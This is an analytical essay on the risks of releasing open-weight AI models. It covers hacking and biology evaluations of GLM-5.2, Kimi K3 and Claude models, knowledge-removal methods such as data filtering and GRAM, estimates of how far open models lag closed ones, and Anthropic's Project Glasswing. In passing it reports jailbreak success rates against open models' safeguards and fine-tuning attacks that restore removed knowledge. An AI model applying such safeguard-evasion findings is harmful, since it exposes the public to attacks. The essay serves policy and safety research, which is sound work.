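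Something like this happened with open models in the summer of 2026. The security company Irregular tests models on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, scored zero on them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, the open model Zhipu released in June, often got through the early stages but solved none of the scenarios. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3, whose weights came out about six weeks after GLM-5.2's, was the first open model to complete one. Irregular attributes the improvement largely to reliability. K3 kept track of what it had done, recovered from failed approaches and turned partial access into a finished attack more consistently than GLM-5.2. A year before, gpt-oss had lacked these abilities.

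K3 solved none of the problems in Irregular's hardest set, which involves finding new flaws in real software. It was a moderate advance over GLM-5.2 and a very large one over gpt-oss.

### Kimi K3 against models with their safeguards off

The joint British and American evaluation of K3 is the best public evidence that a leading open model added little to what the strongest closed models could do. On ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, K3 completed none of the 41 attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models completed an average of 20. The test gives the model the patch that fixed each flaw and awards credit for each stage towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

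A human expert would need about 20 hours to get through the simulated company network. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI describe these results as preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

A large gap in ability doesn't settle how much K3 adds to what attackers have, because the two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards before testing them. This was the right way to measure how far behind K3 was, since it showed the most each model could do, but members of the public can't switch those safeguards off. A criminal may get further with K3, which attempted every attack in the tests without its safeguards getting in the way, than with Fable 5, which is better at hacking but is supposed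 to refuse or cut the conversation short.

So the same results can support either side. If attackers can reliably get round the safeguards on the best closed models, K3 added little risk, because attackers already had a better model. If they can't, K3 may have been the most useful hacking model available to them when it came out.

### GLM-5.2 against models with their safeguards on

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, ran a comparison closer to the choice an attacker faces. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which cites a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it.

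*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's CAISI, gives a more mixed picture of the model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when researchers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any criminal purpose. On sensitive questions about biology, it complied more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

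GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore responded mainly to people who said they meant harm. Most of the requests in a real attack look the same as those in legitimate security work, so an attacker has little reason to say so. The tests also used the model as Zhipu published it, with its safeguards intact.

The same assessment shows how much the closed models' safeguards matter to the comparison. With their outer safeguards disabled, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 therefore gave attackers no ability that closed models hadn't already reached. But it may have added a good deal to what a model will actually do for a stranger, as SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 suggests.

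SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest. That seems right for these models, and it is a problem for the claim that open release adds little risk. That claim is strongest when closed models are easy to misuse and weakens as closed companies get better at preventing misuse. Companies have more reason to invest in safeguards as their models become more dangerous, so the harm an open model adds may grow with capability even if open models stay equally far behind closed ones.

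### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

All of this assumes that a more capable model is also more dangerous. If developers could leave out the dangerous knowledge and keep everything else, M(c) would stay low as c increased, and much of the dispute would disappear.

OpenAI tried a mild version of data filtering with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the text from several sources related to biology. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those sources. The two models were about equally good at biology, so halving the text had made no obvious difference.

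O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of some of them entirely. A program first searched every training document for suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter removed any document with at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

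The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology without answer choices. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, whereas the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This makes sense because a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning, rather than recover knowledge that a safeguard had hidden.

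There are good reasons not to treat this as a solution yet. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried took about 17 hours on two chips, and the attacker OpenAI imagined could use far more computing power. The tests also measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, it could use the information well. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

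O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a model with 6.9 billion weights, which can do little more than repeat what it has just read, but less so for a much stronger model that could draw conclusions from fifty papers taken together.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including people developing vaccines. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this by storing dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that a developer can remove. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of artificial neurons to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology texts, it can use everything it knows, but the virology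 neurons do most of the learning. Deleting those neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those texts.

In one experiment, the team trained an 800-million-weight model with four removable groups of weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training the model on that subject. General performance held up, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore as in a model trained on filtered data. A developer can keep or delete each group, so one training run yields sixteen different models. GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels showing which texts were sensitive, which is closer to what a real developer faces.

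A company could use this to publish a model without its virology group and offer the full version to approved laboratories through its own servers. Amodei cited the research in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The largest model in the experiments had five billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The experiments measured how well the models predicted the next piece of text, which is only indirect evidence of whether they could help with an attack.

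Larger models pose a further difficulty. Roland and colleagues report that removal worked better in them, but measured this relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Suppose that after its virology group is deleted, a small model knows as much virology as an ordinary small model does 30% of the way through training, while a large model knows only as much as an ordinary large model does at 10%. Removal has worked better in the large model, but that model may still know more virology, because a large model may learn more in the first tenth of its training than a small one learns in all of it. In the team's results, the larger models did remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, a large enough model might pass it even after the deletion.

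Hacking skills will probably be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of virology. Most businesses don't need a model trained on how viruses spread between mammals, but they want one that can find and fix software faults, and much of the same knowledge helps someone exploit those faults. Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

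Kimi K3 provides a hint that a model can become very good at programming without becoming equally good at hacking. The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other things because Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude, as American officials allege, and Anthropic's filters would have blocked most of the answers about advanced attacks.

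## The claim that restriction is futile

Withholding even a model that would greatly help attackers may seem pointless if another company is about to publish a similar one. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren made this argument about hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June 2026, two months after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just told organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) took this warning to mean that nobody could keep such abilities in friendly hands any longer, and he agreed.

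The argument has three steps:

1. Once one developer has reached a capability level, reaching it again soon becomes cheap.
2. Someone who can reach it cheaply will publish the weights.
3. So a developer who withholds weights at that level achieves nothing.

There is good evidence that costs fall and that open developers follow closed ones within months. This doesn't show that restriction is futile, because everyone having a capability next year is different from everyone having it today.

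### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Google DeepMind paid for the study, and its staff worked on it with staff from Epoch AI. One benchmark can't cover several years, since models soon score close to 100% on it, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. To measure how much extra computing alone raises a model's score on that scale, the team compared models within families that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same data and methods. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods.

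By the central estimate, better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. If the price of computing stays the same, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three.

Those figures are much less certain than they look, because they depend on which of Meta's model families is used to measure the effect of extra computing.

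| Years after first reaching the capability | Fourfold fall a year (Llama 2) | Sixfold fall a year (central estimate) | Twentyfold fall a year (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $17 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $2.8 million | $250,000 |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | $12,500 |

Ho and colleagues can't explain the Llama 3.1 result and are suspicious of it, and their full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. Cheaper chips lower costs further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At that rate, the central figure after three years would drop to roughly $210,000.

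Costs were falling before chatbots. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition model of 2012, had dropped 44-fold by 2019. That is a factor of only 1.7 a year, though, and at that pace the $100 million capability would take almost ten years to reach $0.5 million. So it seems safe to assume that costs will fall steadily, but not that a capability will become cheap by a particular date.

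The estimates also cover only the final training run. A developer has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments too. It also needs to know the better methods, which rivals may keep secret.

If costs fall sixfold a year, a $100 million capability still costs about $55 million after four months and $35 million after seven. If open models catch up that quickly, it is because a few well-funded companies are choosing to spend the money and give away the result, not because anyone can now afford to build one. For the first year or so, the prediction that "someone will release it" therefore depends on what those companies decide, and only later on what the wider world does.

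### How far behind open models are

The fullest account of how far open-weight models lag in hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. It tested models on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as taking a program apart or attacking a website. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight required at least ten years of such experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

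The open models were further behind on long attacks. AISI ran each model ten times on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

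The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task at its developer's advertised price and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

In July AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model later matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model could complete AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was just under five months.

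Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, comes from an index that combines many security benchmarks. GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Epoch AI advises caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

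The lag is shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general benchmarks to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

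### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests rather than the models. There are at least four different estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* places GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4 on a widely used general index, while CAISI, using its own tests, found its general ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was several months older.

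| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index that yaroslavvb used | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models seems to depend a good deal on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can train towards tests they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

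The estimates also measure the lag to different dates. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Raschka, counting 29 days later, put it 93 days behind, although the model had not got any worse. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months likewise runs to mid-October, several weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. It would be closer to AISI's if it ran only to the day the weights were released. The lag at release matters most to defenders because it is how much warning they had.

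The measured lag also depends on which closed models are compared. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A comparison that included unreleased models would show longer lags.

Trends in how far open models lag behind closed ones are hard to read. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so it grew slightly while AISI's hacking lag was shrinking. The general lag peaked on yaroslavvb's chart at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at its smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two sources use different tests, but a single strong release can also cut the lag by months at once.

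No estimate here is as long as a year, and none is zero.

### What a delay is worth

A restriction that only postpones a release still prevents whatever harm the model would have done in the meantime. In the simplest case,

value of delay = L × h

where L is the number of months by which withholding postpones the capability's arrival in open form, and h is the harm that open weights at that level would add per month. The numbers in this table are invented.

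| What the model can do for an attacker | Harm avoided per month (h) | 12-month delay | 6-month delay | 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write better scam emails | 1 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Speed up a skilled hacker | 10 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Let a novice do a skilled hacker's work | 50 | 600 | 300 | 150 |

For a given lag, delay becomes more valuable as models become more capable, which weakens the futility argument. A shorter lag makes delay less valuable at a given level of capability and so strengthens the argument, but both may change at once. If the lag fell from twelve months to three while the harm per month rose from 1 to 10, the value of delay would rise from 12 to 30. A shrinking lag therefore doesn't prove that withholding no longer matters, because the harm per month may have grown.

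In April, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote on Interconnects that it was "a total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed laboratory's abilities. By the autumn, Lambert thought the monthly harm was smaller than many people had feared. More than a month after GLM-5.3 reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview, there was little public sign of disaster. Lambert argued that a leak of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

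A run of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" had been the right word for what was coming. Lambert's evidence suggests that h was well short of catastrophic for a model of that level. But acceleration means that harm arrives earlier, and the formula counts that. If an open release of Mythos in April would have started the extra break-ins five months sooner, withholding it prevented five months of them.

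One weakness of the formula is that it assumes harm comes in a steady flow, as fraud does. Some harm may come in a single burst, for example if attackers rush to use every old flaw that a new model can find. Delay would then only postpone the burst, and would help little unless something changed in the meantime. But delay gives defenders time to find flaws first, whether or not they use it well. Trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic.

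### Who publishes first

Only some developers can use the excuse that others already have the capability. Here, a leader is the first developer to publish weights at a given level of capability, and a follower is a developer that publishes after an equally capable open model is available.

When Amazon published Ergo in December, K3.1 Pro's weights had already been available for 27 days, and K3.1 Pro scored higher on Raschka's general index (337 to Ergo's 323). Amazon could fairly have argued that keeping Ergo closed would deny attackers very little, provided that K3.1 Pro was also ahead in hacking and biology, which a general index can't show.

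Moonshot could not have said this about K3.1 Pro. Shortly before the model's release, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open model had ever come so close to the best closed ones. On one index it beat Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and trailed only Opus 5.5. It was also the first open model that AISI found to be on a par with Mythos 5. Moonshot could point to closed models with the same abilities, but how far that excuses the release depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

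The claim that restriction is futile is weakest when a closed company at the frontier makes it. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, there would have been no lag between closed and open models at that level of capability. The months of lag that critics call too short to matter exist only because Anthropic and other companies in its position withheld their weights.

Holding back a model may cause a useful delay even if the leading developer is right that someone else would soon have released a similar one. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers are each able to publish a dangerous model, and that each would do so at a random time, after 20 months on average. The first release would then come after about four months. If one of the five drops out, it would come after about five. That extra month matters little for a weak model and perhaps a lot for a very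 dangerous one. If all five agree to hold back for a year, the first release comes a year later.

The futility argument, like the argument from low marginal risk, is therefore more convincing as a reason for one developer to publish than as an objection to a rule that binds every developer. A rule that bound only some of them would have less effect. This worry is behind much of the American debate, since Chinese companies published most of the strongest open models of 2026 and an American law wouldn't bind them. An American ban on publishing a model weaker than K3.1 Pro would have kept little from anyone, but a ban on publishing a much stronger one could have kept it from the public for months, until a Chinese developer caught up.

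### What decides the length of the lag

The lag depends on what companies and governments do, including whether they restrict anything, but people who argue that restriction is futile often treat it as fixed.

Limited access to chips is one cause of the lag. Epoch AI calculates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A company that has to spend $35 million or more on computing to match a recent closed model will take longer if it can't get the chips. Chips matter less for improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, about two months after GLM-5.2. Because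 GLM-5.2's weights were already public, any other company with the skill and the chips could have tried something similar. An open release can therefore shorten the lag at the next level too, by giving followers a better starting point.

Distillation, or training on closed models' answers, is another possible but disputed cause. Lambert thought in April that it helped open models keep pace on well-known benchmarks, though not necessarily by much. Closed companies could lengthen the lag by catching the accounts that do it if distillation matters, but otherwise they would put a lot of effort into detection for little change.

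Theft would end the lag more suddenly if someone stole a frontier model's weights and posted them online, because the public would have a model at that level almost immediately. A government that stole the weights and kept them private would have the model without changing the public lag. Toner lists stopping China from stealing American frontier models among the measures that many advocates of restriction actually mean when they talk about preventing the spread of AI. Unlike most of the others, this measure takes nothing away from people who use open models lawfully.

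Finally, followers decide when to release their weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. That work doesn't seem to have achieved much, since Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But the pause shows that an open developer can wait when it sees a reason to. The lag would grow without any law if developers made a few more such decisions, or if a few companies concluded that giving away their best model no longer pays.

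### What restriction costs

Delay also holds back the benefits of open weights. If b is the benefit that an open release would bring per month, and F is any cost of the restriction that doesn't depend on how long it lasts, then

net value of delay = L × (h - b) - F

Suppose first that F is zero. If harm is 10 a month and benefit is 4, a six-month delay gains 36 and a one-month delay gains 6. If harm is 2 and benefit is 4, the six-month delay loses 12 and the one-month delay loses 2. A shorter delay reduces the gain or loss, but doesn't turn a gain into a loss. If a rival is about to publish anyway, withholding a model does little good and little damage, because users will soon have the rival's model. In this case, the speed at which rivals follow is not a reason to publish.

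It becomes a reason once the fixed cost F is large. With F at 10, the six-month delay in the first case still has a net value of 26, but the one-month delay now has a net value of -4. The best version of the futility argument is that these fixed costs can include lasting damage, while the restriction gains only a few weeks of delay.

The size of F depends on the restriction. A company that keeps its own weights private for a while loses almost nothing beyond the benefits of releasing them. A country that bans open models loses much more. Lambert argues that it would immediately, and probably permanently, lose its influence over the technology, and that another country would become the technology's centre. Lambert also does not think the world can rely on one private company to decide how secure its essential infrastructure is. Governments can also misjudge which models are dangerous, as Anthropic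 says the American government did in June.

A restriction meant to last indefinitely faces the problem that Toner illustrates with uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is about how to enforce limits on AI, acknowledges that inspectors would have to watch more and more computing over time, or a large amount from the start. On the sixfold estimate, a government that wanted to stop anyone from reaching the $100 million capability would begin by watching the few companies able to spend that much. Three years later it would have to watch everyone able to spend half a million dollars, including many ordinary businesses and university departments. Toner expects such a regime to fail and to damage people's freedom in the process.

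Toner doesn't extend this to short delays. She values the current practice of keeping the newest models closed for some months, which a company can do without inspectors.

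## The claim that society will adapt

Toner wants people to use the months before an open release to prepare. Some supporters of open weights are less worried and expect society to get used to powerful open models much as it got used to cars and the internet. But evidence that people can get used to a new technology is not evidence that they can prepare for a known danger, or vice versa.

### Learning by exposure and preparing in advance

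Getting used to open models means learning from gradual exposure. Each release is a little more capable than the last, some people misuse it, and everyone else improves their defences before the next one. This only works if the harm starts small. Once experts have identified a danger, preparing means having defences ready before it becomes widespread. This can work even if the danger would arrive all at once, provided there is enough time to prepare.

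*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls these reactive and proactive adaptation. It defines adapting to AI as reducing the harm an AI capability does once it exists and has spread, without changing which capabilities developers create or who gets them. A town that builds a sea wall adapts to climate change in the same sense, since the wall doesn't reduce emissions.

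Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm from start to finish to find where it can be interrupted. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs and sell them. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to. They call this avoidance. Defence means making the attack fail, for example by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy means limiting the damage after a successful theft. For example, if the company has planted false documents on its servers, a buyer can't tell which designs work.

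These measures work equally well whether the criminal's model is open or closed. Bernardi and colleagues therefore think society could keep more of the benefits of open release by adapting than by restricting openness, the main alternative.

Bernardi and colleagues don't expect society to adapt by itself. Fewer pedestrians die on the roads partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns. Society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking that it works. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. A country that has just suffered an attack has learned something about the risk, but it still has to complete most of the cycle.

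### How much time defenders need

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. Preparation succeeds if

A - W ≥ D

where W is the date of the warning, A is the date when the capability becomes widely available, and D is the time the defence needs. If the warning comes in January and someone publishes the weights in July, a defence that takes four months will be ready and one that takes ten months won't.

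Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay A by keeping new models closed for longer, and researchers can make W earlier by improving their forecasts, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Defenders can also try to shorten D.

If nobody sees a capability coming until a closed model has it, the buffer is the lag between closed and open models. AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for hacking and treats it as time to prepare. In Irregular's tests of one kind of attack, closed models first completed the multi-stage scenarios in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 did so that summer.

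The condition can fail as models become more capable, even if the lag stays the same. D may grow because a better model finds more flaws to fix, or shrink because the model can also help write the fixes. Either way, being late is worse when the model can do more damage.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest attempt to use an adaptation buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to give the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

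The first finds included a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws.

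Anthropic warned that defending the world's software "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. If that is right, the timing condition would fail for software as a whole but might still hold for the most important programs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and said it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. About five months after that forecast, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

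Companies with their own security teams made quick progress. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster because the companies were fixing their own code.

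Open-source software was slower, because much of it depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software. The count below is from 2 November, two days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
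| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had acknowledged this problem in May, writing that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about software flaws, judges the project harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones between early September and November. Those figures come from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, which lists fewer fixes than Anthropic's headline count. An earlier report by VulnCheck's researcher, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), put the September totals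 at 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 in the headline count. The headline count rose by another 208 over the next two months. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Even by the higher count, at about 104 fixes a month, maintainers would need roughly three and a half years to deal with the other 4,458 reports. The true backlog is smaller, because many reports are duplicates or mistakes. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of those, 19 were not security flaws, and he confirmed six as low severity. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so other projects may have more flaws to find,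 but every mistaken report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real one.

Others doubted that the model was special. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports his doubts. Partners found many more flaws after April, but they were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The evidence is stronger that Mythos Preview was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack, a skill that makes fast patching more important.

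### From a patch to a protected user

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a patch and people install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch is available, so that users have time to update, but many users take longer. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws attackers were exploiting typically took three months to patch.

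Suppose a maintainer writes a patch 14 days after hearing about a flaw, and a hospital takes another 90 days to install it. The hospital is protected on day 104. The details of the flaw become public on day 59, so for the last 45 days anyone can read how to exploit it.

The hospital may be exposed for longer, because a patch shows where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks before the official details appear. An attacker who starts from the patch could have 90 days to attack the hospital rather than 45. Publishing the patch sooner helps only if users also install it sooner.

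Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the hospital's timetable, a maintainer had to hear about a flaw by about 23 July for users to be safe when the weights came out. But Garrity's September count of the ledger implies that Anthropic had sent maintainers only about 2,300 reports by early that month, fewer than half the total it had sent by November. So most of the reports came too late, unless maintainers and users moved much faster than in the hospital example.

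The restricted period still helped. Firefox users are safer because Mozilla had the model first, and fixing one flaw in a program that billions of devices use may matter more than fixing hundreds in obscure ones. Other defenders also organised. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, had processed over 20,000 findings by late June and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects. The coalition removes duplicates and sends maintainers reports in batches.

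The benefits were uneven, however. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, but in June it was giving Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that the project would give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage without restoring lasting control. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, which should spread the advantage further. A small clinic with no security staff still depends on others to write its patches and remind it to install them.

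### Vaccines take longer than patches

AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and the lag may be different in biology. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability is four months. That is long enough to patch some software but far too short to develop a vaccine.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, about eleven months later. That was unusually fast, and it built on years of earlier research. At the end of 2021, about half of the world's people still hadn't had a full course. If open models became able to help someone make a dangerous pathogen four months after closed models did, a government that began work on a vaccine only when closed models reached that point would be at least seven months late, even at the pace of 2020.

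Some biological defences are quicker. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, an example of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. Governments can require these checks without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, although the checks work well only if nearly every seller does them. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more closely, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. A national stockpile could take years to fund and fill, but a government can start buying masks before anyone knows which virus is coming.

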